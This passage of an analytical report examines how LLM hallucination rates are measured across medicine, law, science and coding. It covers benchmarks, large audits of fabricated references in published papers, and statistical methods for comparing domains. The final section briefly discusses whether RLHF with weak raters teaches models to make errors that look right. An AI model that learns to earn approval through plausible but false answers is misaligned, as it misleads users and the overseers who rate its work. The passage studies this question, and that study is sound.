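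*Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models in Electronic Health Record Applications* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers only studies that used real health records. It includes 196 studies, of which 51 (26%) were in radiology. More than half of the radiology studies involved documentation, such as writing reports. Radiologists already write up their findings as text, which gives researchers convenient material. Only 11 of the 196 studies covered summarising records, and 10 covered communication with patients. Omissions from summaries are hard to notice, so more studies of that task would be especially useful.

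Even within one specialty, studies can be too different to combine. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, reviewed 187 evaluations. Of these, 45 used real patient data, and another 48 didn't give enough detail to tell. Only 19 included images, although eye doctors depend on them, and only four took place in a working clinic. When Zhang and colleagues pooled 28 tests of diagnosis, the average accuracy was 59.4%, and GPT-3.5 scored higher than its successor, GPT-4. It is more likely that researchers gave the two models different cases than that the older model was better at diagnosis. If so, the choice of cases can also change which of two domains appears to have more errors.

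### Exam scores and practice scores

Medicine has many licensing exams, which come with answer keys. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, reviewed 39 medical benchmarks: 21 of knowledge, 15 of clinical practice and three of both. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on questions in the style of the US licensing exam, 45% to 69% on practice tasks, and 40% to 50% on safety assessments. The exam results alone would make medicine look like a low-error domain.

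Gong and colleagues conclude that exam scores are misleading proxies for clinical readiness. That seems right, but the size of the gap between the two is uncertain because the benchmarks use different cases and scoring rules. For example, the 60% they quote for HealthBench, an OpenAI test, comes from grading conversations against criteria written by physicians, so it doesn't mean that the model failed 40% of patients.

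*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) allows a cleaner comparison because it uses the same cases in both formats. It turns 1,387 cases from medical board exams into simulated consultations, where the model has to ask for information that the written version supplies. The accuracy of the 15 models was roughly 13 to 39 percentage points lower in the consultations. It also differed by 7 to 8 points between simulated patients with the lowest and highest levels of education. Written cases therefore seem to miss many errors, though simulated patients may be easier or harder to talk to than real ones.

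### Legal questions as a lawyer would ask them

The two best-known studies of legal hallucinations come from overlapping teams that included researchers at Stanford. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested general-purpose models on questions about US federal court cases. Legal Dive, a trade news site, reported its hallucination rates as 69% to 88%, while *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) gives a range from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. These models are now long out of date. The results also depended heavily on the question. The models hallucinated at least 75% of the time when asked about a court's core ruling, and most did no better than guessing when asked how one case related to another. With more easy questions, the overall rate would have been lower.

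Magesh and colleagues then tested commercial legal research tools, which search a legal database before answering. Their study is the source of the 17% to 33% hallucination rates that Demir cites. One vendor, Lexis, had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", as quoted in LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). The test results don't strictly contradict the advertisement, which covered only the linked citations. A tool can link to a real case while misdescribing it, and the researchers counted any response that contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a point.

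These percentages are shares of queries, so they can't be compared with the Princeton team's rates for ChatGPT, which are shares of citations. They are also out of date. *Fact or Fiction?*, a Princeton thesis, found that Westlaw's research tool had improved since earlier tests but still hallucinated. Demir notes that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

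Lou and Shin argue that other legal benchmarks, which test reasoning, miss what people without lawyers need. In every legal benchmark they know of, someone with legal training has selected the relevant facts, put them in order and framed the question. A tenant facing eviction may instead describe months of arguments with a landlord and leave out the date on the notice. In 2013, 98% of tenants in New York eviction cases had no lawyer. Self-represented litigants also account for most of the recorded court cases involving hallucinations, so legal benchmarks leave out the conditions in which many of those errors probably arose.

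Lou and Shin tested this on 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark based on law exams. They added typing errors to every second, third or fourth word, or surrounded the question with sentences describing beautiful scenery. The three small OpenAI models generally became less accurate, and their ranking changed. But with only 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points, and the models were already old. The experiment also didn't test what happens when a person leaves out an important fact, which may be the more serious problem. Lou and Shin present the experiment as an illustration, and their argument doesn't depend on it.

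### Which domain is worst?

A benchmark that covers several domains should allow a fairer comparison. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four academic fields and checked 69,557 citations against three scholarly databases. The share of fabricated citations was 26.6% in language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate science and 50.1% in structural engineering.

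This ranking could partly reflect how well the databases cover each field. Naser counted a citation as fabricated unless it closely matched an entry in at least one database. When another model searched the web for 75 unmatched citations, eight turned out to be real. If the databases cover structural engineering less well than AI, more genuine structural engineering citations would count as fabricated.

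Differences within a field can be as large as those between fields. Naser cites an earlier study in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. All ten models also fabricated more when asked for "recent" works than when asked for "seminal" ones. Naser gives the rates as 74.1% and 55.0%, which can't be reconciled with the overall rate of about 42%, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size.

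When Naser asked about the same topics without requesting references, the models produced no citations in 3,030 answers. Lawyers and academics need references for their work, but a manager asking for advice on pricing usually doesn't. So fabricated citations would be rarer in management even if the advice there were wrong more often.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compared more varied domains. The researchers wrote or collected 950 opening questions on law, academic research, medical guidelines and coding, and had a second model ask two follow-up questions in each conversation. Outside coding, the models had to cite sources for their claims. An automated judge then looked up each source and checked whether it existed and supported the claim. The table shows the hallucination rates of two models from late 2025, with and without web search.

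| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

Without search, Opus hallucinated almost twice as often in medicine as in law. With search, its rate was highest in law, but the four domains were so close that their order means little. For GPT-5.2, the order of the domains was the same in both settings. So which domain is worst can depend on the model and on whether it may search the web.

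The coding column also uses a different unit. In the other domains, the percentage is the share of claims that were hallucinated, but in coding it is the share of responses with at least one invented package, function or similar item. If each response contained five independent items or claims, Opus's 25.7% in coding would correspond to an error rate of about 6% per item, and its 44.8% in law would mean that 95% of answers contained at least one hallucination. The gap between law and coding might be much wider if both were measured in the same unit.

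A factually true response could also count as a hallucination if the cited source didn't support it. Such failures were far more common than false references. Web search reduced Opus's reference failures on research questions from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still lacked support in the source.

### Harder questions can outweigh the domain

Fan and colleagues mention that models in the GPT-5 family had a hallucination rate of about 1% on LongFact, an older benchmark about well-documented topics. On their own benchmark, GPT-5 averaged 71.8%. The two tests use different scoring methods, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the choice of questions can matter more than the choice of domain.

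HalluHard also took the questions for its four domains from different sources. Most of the legal questions came from the earlier study by Magesh and colleagues, and some resembled past bar exam questions. Half of the research questions were based on papers with only 5 to 30 citations. The lower rate for law could therefore mean that models have learned more about law, or that a standard question about evidence is easier than a question about an obscure paper.

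Fan and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to separate these explanations, with 350 short questions on art, geography, history, research and science. Some were about things that didn't exist, and others about obscure but real artworks and papers. Models often declined to answer questions about the invented things and guessed about the obscure ones. Hallucination did not seem to depend on the domain. With about 50 questions per category, the experiment could have missed moderate differences between domains, but it suggests that how well known a fact is matters more than its subject.

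*PHRBench* (2026) tested 18 models with hallucinated material added to their context. All 18 became less accurate in chemistry, biomedicine and physics, and 17 became less accurate in coding.

Benchmark questions often end up online and then in a model's training data, and the model's familiarity with them can also distort a ranking. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording the questions reduced accuracy most in law and ethics, by 19.8 percentage points each. Scores on the original wording would then overstate models' ability more in law and ethics than in other subjects.

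### What is the cost of a wrong answer?

A model that doesn't know the answer can guess or decline, and benchmarks treat this choice differently. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 questions to 36 models in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the sciences. They told the models that declining was better than giving a wrong answer, and scored them with the formula

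index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

where c is the number of correct answers, i incorrect, p partially correct and a declined. A correct answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth.

Figures from Jackson and colleagues show how much this rule matters. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting was both right more often and wrong more often than Claude 4.5 Haiku. The number of wrong answers and the scores in the table are calculated from the published rates.

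| | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 39% | 16% |
| Incorrect | about 49% | about 22% |
| Declined or partially correct | about 12% | about 62% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs nothing | 39 | 16 |
| Score if it costs half a point | 14 | 5 |
| Score if it costs one point | −10 | −6 |

GPT-5 scores higher than Haiku when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.8 points, and Haiku scores higher when the penalty is above that. The right penalty depends on the use. A student looking for ideas may prefer the model that guesses, while a nurse checking a dose would want the one that declines.

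The scoring rule could also change the order of two domains. Suppose a model often declines medical questions but nearly always answers business questions. Medicine would look better under a high penalty for wrong answers, and worse if the test counted only correct answers. Jackson and colleagues don't publish a ranking of domains, because they scaled the scores separately within each one. They report that Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and the sciences.

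Jackson and colleagues tested candidate questions on models from many labs to make sure the final set was hard enough, so the raw scores couldn't show which domain is most dangerous. If models usually get 95% of ordinary health questions right and 80% of ordinary legal questions, keeping only the hard ones in each domain could make models look equally bad at both.

Refusals can affect an error rate even when they aren't penalized. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested how often coding models invent software packages, and refusal rates ranged from 1.27% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 31.51% for GPT-5.4-mini. If both models invented a package in 5% of all attempts, excluding refusals would raise the rate to 5.1% for Haiku and 7.3% for GPT-5.4-mini.

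### Striking results and famous failures

Readers don't learn of every result, because researchers leave some unpublished and some publications go unnoticed. Du and colleagues warn that the studies of health records they reviewed may favour positive results, and Matsuoka and colleagues note that their review leaves out unpublished work. Neither review measured how many disappointing results stayed unpublished.

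Honestly reported results can mislead if only the striking ones are published. Suppose 20 teams each test a model on 100 questions, and its true accuracy is 75%. By chance alone, we would expect the best result to be about 83% and the worst about 67%. A journal might publish the best result as a breakthrough, or a newspaper might report the worst as a scandal. Reporting only the best model in a study has a similar effect. Matsuoka and colleagues found an average accuracy of 0.73 when they averaged the models in each study and 0.78 when they used only the best one.

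Benchmark designers have an incentive to make tests hard, because a test on which the best models already score 95% can't distinguish between them or show much future progress. Fan and colleagues explicitly set out to replace benchmarks that had become too easy. New hallucination benchmarks therefore tend to produce high error rates by design, and a domain with several of them can look worse than one whose main test is an old exam.

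Famous failures may also influence what researchers test next. Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024), the university's account of the study by Dahl and colleagues, opens with the lawyer from *Mata v. Avianca*. Stanford HAI's introduction to the later study of commercial tools also mentions invented cases cited by a New York lawyer. The case helped explain to readers why the research mattered, though this doesn't prove that it inspired the research.

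In the Princeton study, Liu and colleagues modelled their test prompts on flagged filings and took their categories of error from real filings, as Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), a newer benchmark for checking legal claims against a given source, refers readers to Charlotin's database for examples of the problem. Fan and colleagues reused Magesh's legal questions, so a choice made in one study can carry over into others.

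Tests based on real failures are more realistic and useful for building tools that catch known errors, but they reproduce the selection bias in the record of those failures. The Princeton categories cover only faulty citations, so they don't include a brief that omits the client's best argument. Researchers basing a similar test for consulting on real failures would have only the Deloitte report and a few others to work from.

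### What would a fair comparison need?

To compare domains fairly, researchers would have to test the same version of a model in each one, at about the same time and with the same access to the web. In Naser's study, the fabrication rate ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a wider range than the one between academic fields. If one study had tested biomedicine with GPT-5-mini and another had tested AI research with Claude Haiku 4.5, biomedicine would almost certainly have had the lower measured rate, although its rate was higher when Naser used the same models for both.

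The tasks in a benchmark or study should be a random sample of what people in each domain ask, including requests without an answer key. Companies that run chatbots have these requests, but confidentiality makes them hard to share, especially in law and medicine. A researcher could instead recruit professionals who agree to have their AI use recorded, though these volunteers may be more careful than their colleagues.

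Each domain would also need equally thorough checking, which is slow. Two postgraduates took about ten hours to extract and check some 120 claims for Fan and colleagues. Giving every reviewer the same amount of time wouldn't be enough, because a false citation is quicker to find than a bad forecast. Researchers could plant known errors in some of the documents and see how many the reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers caught 90% of the planted errors in legal briefs and 45% in consulting reports. If they found the same number of real errors in each, the consulting reports would probably contain about twice as many. This assumes that the planted errors were about as hard to spot as the real ones.

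That leaves claims that nobody can verify. Suppose reviewers check 100 claims from each of two domains, with these invented results:

| | Law | Consulting |
|---|---|---|
| True | 85 | 54 |
| False | 10 | 6 |
| Unverifiable | 5 | 40 |
| Error rate if unverifiable claims count as true | 10% | 6% |
| Error rate without unverifiable claims | 10.5% | 10% |
| Error rate if unverifiable claims count as false | 15% | 46% |

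Law has the higher error rate if unverifiable claims count as correct, the two domains are almost equal if those claims are excluded, and consulting's rate is about three times law's if they count as errors. Researchers should choose one rule before they see the results and apply it to every domain. They should also publish the number of unverifiable claims, so that readers can see that the true error rate is between 10% and 15% in law and between 6% and 46% in consulting.

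## How many failures turn up when outputs are checked without waiting for a report?

Audits don't depend on anyone reporting an error. The largest have been in scientific publishing, where papers are public and software can check whether each cited work exists. In May 2026 two teams published audits of about 2.5 million papers each. Both covered PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, but the fabrication rates they reported for it differ by a factor of about twenty.

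### Fabricated references in medical papers

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter to The Lancet, covers the open-access part of the archive from 1 January 2023 to 18 February 2026. This set contained 2,471,758 papers with 125.6 million references. The team checked only the 97.1 million references (77%) that had a PubMed identifier, the number the medical index PubMed gives each article it lists. Most of the rest were to websites, books and reports.

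Software looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record with what the citing paper had printed. A mismatch could mean that the cited article was invented, or only that the authors had garbled a real title. For example, one paper cited "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", probably a careless version of a longer title about people with intellectual disabilities. Software removed entries it had misread, and a small Claude model screened out mismatches like this one. The team then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, two other large databases and Google Scholar, and counted a title as fabricated if it appeared in none of them.

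The search found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fake. The rate was higher in review articles, which summarise earlier research (16.7 per 10,000), than in other papers (10.6 per 10,000).

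When three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries, they judged 91% of the system's findings correct, so about 360 of the 4,046 findings may be false alarms. Nobody measured how many fabrications the system missed. According to Practical Neurology, the analysis could not determine what caused the fabrications. Some look like the work of paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of low-quality or fraudulent papers. For instance, two authors are listed together on 11 papers in one surgical journal, which contain 15 fabricated references in total.

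Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. That leaves about 45 papers, or 1.6%, with a correction, retraction or other notice. By comparison, 6% of drug side effects reach the official reporting system in the median study. Some of the audited papers were only weeks old at the time, so the share with a notice should rise somewhat.

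### Counting what chatbots added

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate how many more references fail to match any known work than before chatbots. They do not decide which references are fake. They examined 111 million references from 2020 to 2025, most of them from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which are preprint sites where researchers post papers that have not yet gone through a journal's review. The rest came from 374,807 papers, a random tenth of the recent papers in PubMed Central.

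Software extracted the title of each reference, searched for it in an index built from two large databases, and found 95.1% of the titles. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then removed references that weren't academic works and corrected titles the software had misread, which left 1.54% without a match. A final search on Google Scholar reduced that share further.

Some real works are in no database, so Zhao and colleagues use the share of references with no match before late 2022 as a baseline. As a hypothetical example, if 1.0% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.3% had none in 2025, they would estimate that 0.3% of the 2025 references were hallucinated. The table shows their actual estimates for August 2025.

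| Collection | Main subjects | Share of references hallucinated | Number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

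A few reckless authors could not account for most of this. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points.

### Why the audits disagree about PubMed Central

| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from PubMed Central | 2.47 million, open access only | 374,807, a random sample |
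| Period | January 2023 to February 2026 | 2020 to 2025 |
| References left out | Those without a PubMed identifier | Those that don't look like academic works |
| What counts | A title that is in no database, attached to a PubMed identifier | Unmatched titles in excess of the level before chatbots |
| Rate in late 2025 | 0.013% (October to December) | 0.27% (August) |

The Lancet audit found that 0.004% of the references it checked over its whole period were fabricated. The rate reported by Zhao and colleagues, 0.27%, is 65 times as high, but the Lancet average is lowered by the inclusion of 2023, when fabrications were rare. The closest match in time is the last quarter of 2025, when Topaz and colleagues counted 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. At about 39 checked references per paper, that is 0.013% of references, which reduces the ratio to about 21. Fabrications were still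 increasing that autumn, so the ratio for August itself was probably higher.

Most of the gap probably comes from the PubMed identifier, because nonexistent articles are never assigned one. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) points out that few journals ask authors for these numbers. Publishers or the archive probably add them later, using software that looks for the closest match. A fake reference would then get an identifier only if the software mistook it for a real article.

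A chatbot can also attach a real identifier to an invented article. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o gave 33 of its fabricated references a DOI, a permanent code for finding an article online. Of those DOIs, 21 led to real but unrelated articles and 12 led nowhere. The Lancet audit could catch fakes with a misleading identifier, but it left out those with no PubMed identifier.

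The two audits would agree if only a little over 1% of the references that the Lancet audit left out were fake. At a rate of 0.27%, the papers in that audit would contain about 1,370 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers. The same 10,000 papers contain roughly 115,000 references that Topaz and colleagues didn't check.

The higher estimate could also be wrong, in either direction. It counts anything that made references harder to match after 2022, so it would be too high if, say, authors had begun to cite more journals that the databases don't cover. But Zhao and colleagues also accept a title as real if Google Scholar shows that several papers cite it, even when nobody can find the work, so a fabricated reference counts as real once several papers have copied it. Such entries have multiplied in Google Scholar since 2024, so this method may miss more fakes every year.

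A smaller check with a random sample suggests that the Lancet figure is much too low. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) report that Nature's news team and the company Grounded AI sampled more than 4,000 publications from 2025 from five large publishers. The company's software ranked them by how suspicious their references looked, and journalists checked the top 100 by hand. In 65 of them, at least one reference pointed to a publication that did not seem to exist. That is 1.6% of the sample, about seven times the Lancet audit's rate for 2025. This is a minimum, because the journalists did not check a few hundred other publications that the software had flagged. The sample covers all subjects, so some of the difference may come from fields outside medicine.

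None of these figures includes real articles cited for claims they don't contain. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased AI citations are the bigger problem, and that researchers are far from being able to detect them.

### When the checker is wrong

An audit can also overstate fabrication. İlter first reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 surveys of language model research could not be traced. Repeating the audit with better methods, İlter found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14% (*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, 2026). The original software had misread valid DOIs by including the text that followed them, and it had extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. It had flagged 939 references, none of them fabricated, and missed all 13 fabricated ones.

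Even the corrected search needed human judgement. Nine of the 13 fakes combined the subject of a real work with invented authors and a changed title or journal. An automatic comparison of author names caught only two of the nine.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) evaluates five available tools on the same 104 references. Badalova and Mayr had verified 71 of these as sound and 33 as fabricated or otherwise faulty. The last column, calculated from their results, shows the error rate that someone would report by trusting each tool, compared with the actual rate of 32%.

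| Tool | Faulty references found (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Share of all references flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 63% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 37% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 55% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 74% |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 65% |

HalluCiteChecker missed almost half of the faulty references, but it came closest to the true rate because its false alarms happened to offset the misses. False alarms matter even more when fakes are rare, as they are in ordinary papers. If 50 of 10,000 references were fake, a tool with RefChecker's results in this test would find about 48 of them but also flag some 5,000 real references. An audit therefore needs a second check, usually by hand, of the references the software flags.

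Several teams have audited computer science conferences in this way. The table gives the share of papers that each found to contain fabricated references.

| Audit | Conferences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | Three on language technology | 0.28% in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS (AI) and USENIX Security | About 5% in 2025, counting only papers with two or more |
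| Denny and colleagues | A symposium on computing education | 2.3% in 2026 |
| GhostCite | Leading AI and security conferences | 1.07% for 2020 to 2025 |

It would be easy to conclude from these numbers that security researchers are more careless than computing teachers, but the teams used different rules.

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) used software to check 17,842 papers for fabricated references. The software flagged 2,950 papers, and the researchers confirmed a fabricated reference in 295 of those. It checked only references that mentioned arXiv or the field's main conferences, so it would have missed fabricated references attributed to journals.

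In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) included real works cited with a substantially wrong list of authors, which raises their count. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, were stricter about incomplete references, counting one only if they could show that it contained false information. They found 3 such references in the symposium's 2025 papers and 17 in its 2026 papers. They also examined 828 references whose authors didn't match the publisher's database. In 229 of them, the error was in the database entry rather than the printed paper.

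The GhostCite figure comes from a summary by the librarian Aaron Tay. It is an average over six years, three of them mostly before ChatGPT, so it was bound to be lower than a figure for 2025 alone.

### What moderators and editors let through

Audits can also measure how well existing checks work. Moderators at arXiv screen manuscripts before they appear on the site. Zhao and colleagues compared accepted papers with 30,981 rejected ones and estimated that 78.8% of non-existent references got through. Moderators aren't asked to check reference lists, so this estimate doesn't show how well they could do it. Their screening still stopped some fakes indirectly, since by August 2025 the hallucination rate was 2.2% in rejected manuscripts, several times the rate in accepted ones.

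To test whether journals remove hallucinated references, the team found the published versions, in PubMed Central, of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. Of the hallucinated references in the preprints, 85.3% remained in the published versions. Rates of hallucinated references were markedly higher in the tenth of journals with the least scientific impact and lower in the top tenth. Among the rest, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear pattern.

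Naddaf and Quill report that Grounded AI's software flags about ten times as many problem citations in manuscripts submitted to publishers as in published work, which suggests that publishers catch a large proportion. This seems to contradict the bioRxiv comparison, but both findings can be right because that comparison includes only papers that a journal eventually published. Journals may be fairly good at rejecting the worst manuscripts but poor at correcting the ones they accept. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, rejected a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. If those papers never appear anywhere, rejecting them lowers the number of fakes in the literature without affecting the 85.3%.

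Authors' checks of their own references are harder to assess. In the experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite, between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references that models produced were hallucinated, a far higher share than in any of the four collections. Either authors remove most of the fakes, or most of their references never came from a chatbot. An audit of finished papers can't distinguish between these explanations, because it doesn't show what the authors deleted.

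Once an error is published, its discovery often depends on chance. Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a French computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, that a dental journal had cited him, but he did not recognise the paper. The reference gave a title resembling one of his preprints, the wrong journal and a DOI that led elsewhere. He reported it in January 2026, and the journal corrected it in March. As in the Deloitte case, the error happened to reach someone who could see at once that it was wrong.

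### Which fields have more?

Zhao and colleagues found markedly higher rates in the social sciences and computer science than in other fields. This ranking is more trustworthy than one based on reported cases, because the team applied the same test everywhere and subtracted each collection's baseline. It is still imperfect because the references came from different kinds of file, such as source files on arXiv and publisher records for SSRN, and the method works less well in fields where references often omit titles.

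AI use seems to explain part of the difference. The team estimated it from the wording of arXiv abstracts, and subfields with more signs of AI writing also had more hallucinated references. The correlation was 0.441, so estimated AI use accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. Individual papers showed the same link. Wording is a rough measure of AI use, so the true link could be stronger. But authors in a hurry may both use more AI and check less, so AI use may not cause all of the link.

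Papers with hallucinated references also had less experienced senior authors. On arXiv, these authors had 62.1% fewer earlier publications than senior authors on comparable papers, and in PubMed Central they had 27.4% fewer. People new to a field may rely more on chatbots or be less able to recognise that a cited paper doesn't exist.

### Court filings

Nobody appears to have published a comparable audit of court filings. Liu and colleagues merged their own list with Charlotin's and counted more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, but someone had already caught every one. Their test of citation checkers also can't be used to estimate how often errors occur in filings, because they planted the errors themselves.

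An audit of legal briefs would be feasible. Liu and colleagues tested a citation checker using 245 federal appeal briefs from before ChatGPT, all available in a free archive. Researchers could check the citations in these briefs and in a random sample from 2026, and attribute any increase in the error rate to chatbots. The older briefs' error rate would not be zero, since the checker found more than ten typing mistakes by the lawyers.

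Zhao and colleagues expect hallucinations to be more common in legal filings, government reports and clinical notes than in science, because science has better indexes and more layers of review. They have no measurements from these other domains. Litigation could turn out better than science, since opposing lawyers have a reason to look for fake citations and most peer reviewers don't.

### What can we know without an audit?

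Suppose litigation and consulting each produce 10,000 documents with AI, and people have checked only some of them. The numbers are invented, and the table assumes that the checkers make no mistakes.

| Invented figures | Litigation | Consulting |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Checked | 2,000 | 100 |
| Found to be bad | 100 | 10 |
| Lowest possible rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Highest possible rate | 81% | 99.1% |

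The true rate is lowest if every unchecked document is fine and highest if every one is bad. If n of N documents are checked and b of those are bad, the rate is between b/N and (b + N − n)/N. In litigation the upper limit is (100 + 8,000)/10,000, or 81%. The economist Charles Manski is known for bounds of this kind, and Srivastava and Sah list them among the methods that could apply to incident databases.

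The two ranges overlap almost completely, so we can't tell which domain has more bad documents. Finding more errors would not help much, because the width of each range depends only on the share of documents that nobody has checked. To rank the two domains with certainty, people would have to check more than 10,000 of the 20,000 documents.

Narrower limits require an assumption. People often check a document because something about it looks wrong, so it may be reasonable to assume that unchecked documents are no worse on average than checked ones. The upper limits then fall to the failure rates among checked documents, and the ranges become 1% to 5% in litigation and 0.1% to 10% in consulting, which still overlap. The assumption may also be false, for example if a consultancy shows outsiders only its best reports.

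Random sampling makes the assumption unnecessary because chance decides which documents get checked. If auditors draw 1,000 of the 10,000 litigation documents at random and find 20 bad ones, the estimate is 2%, plus or minus about 0.9 percentage points. They learn far more than in the table from half as many checks. If a random sample of 1,000 consulting documents contained 45 bad ones, the estimate would be 4.5%, plus or minus 1.3 points, and consulting would almost certainly have the higher rate.

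Finding rare errors takes larger samples. In the Lancet audit, one paper in 458 had a fabricated reference in 2025. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 papers would contain about two such papers, with an 11% chance of containing none. This is one reason the audits of scientific papers rely on software.

### Comparing two lists

If nobody can draw a sample, two separate lists of known failures can give a rough total. Say one list has 200 cases, another has 150, and 60 cases are on both. The first list contains 60 of the second list's 150 cases, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all cases, the total is 200/0.4 = 500. The two lists together name 290 different cases, so another 210 are on neither. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many fish in a second catch are already marked.

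This works only if being on one list makes a case neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Lists based on the same news coverage break that condition. If there were 1,000 cases and newspapers reported 500 of them, the estimate from two lists that draw only on newspapers would be 500, because the unreported cases could not appear on either list. The estimate for the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor would probably be too low for this reason. If instead one list covered mainly federal courts and the other mainly state courts, few cases would be on both, and the estimate would be too high.

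Comparing Charlotin's list with the rulings marked in Westlaw or Lexis would have a similar limit. It could help estimate how many published rulings discuss hallucinations, but not how many briefs contain them, because a fake citation that no judge mentioned can't appear on any of these lists.

### Planting errors to test the checkers

Even a random sample gives the wrong rate if the auditors overlook errors, but planting errors without their knowledge makes it possible to correct for this. If the auditors catch 40 of 50 planted errors, they probably catch about 80% of real ones, so the 20 bad documents found in the litigation sample would suggest about 25 bad documents, or 2.5% of the sample. With only 50 planted errors, the 80% could be off by 11 percentage points either way, which puts the corrected count between 22 and 29, even before allowing for chance in which documents were sampled.

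False alarms need a similar test, with documents that are known to be clean. The two tests combine in one formula:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If auditors flag 5% of documents, catch 80% of the planted errors and wrongly flag 2% of the clean documents, the true error rate is about (5 − 2)/(80 − 2), or 3.8%.

The detection rate can differ greatly between kinds of error. In the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 with search tools found 95.2% of the altered quotations, 83.2% of the misdescribed rulings and 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. If an audit with this system found 50 of each, the real numbers would be about 53, 60 and 95. Applying a single average rate to all three counts would make the errors look equally common, even though wrong page numbers were the most common.

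Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Liu and colleagues made false quotations by replacing one or two words with synonyms. A chatbot may instead invent the whole sentence, which could be easier or harder to catch.

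## Do differences between domains show that weak human rating causes errors?

The uneven record of failures might seem to contain evidence about how developers train models. The argument goes like this:

1. RLHF rewards answers that raters approve of, whether or not they are right.
2. Raters miss more errors in fields they have not mastered.
3. In those fields, models therefore earn rewards for errors that look right, and learn to make more of them.
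4. If failures are more common in fields where models know more than their raters, those fields are a natural experiment in weak oversight, meaning a situation that happens to vary the suspected cause without anyone arranging it.

Such an experiment would help people who ask whether RLHF will work on systems more capable than humans. Filan (2024), in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, notes that people have long seen difficulties with RLHF when models are smarter than the people giving feedback. Fields in which today's models already outperform a typical rater would let researchers study that problem early.

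Weak human rating can plausibly teach a model to make convincing errors, and some experiments support this. But documented failures are a poor way to test it.

### How much do raters miss?

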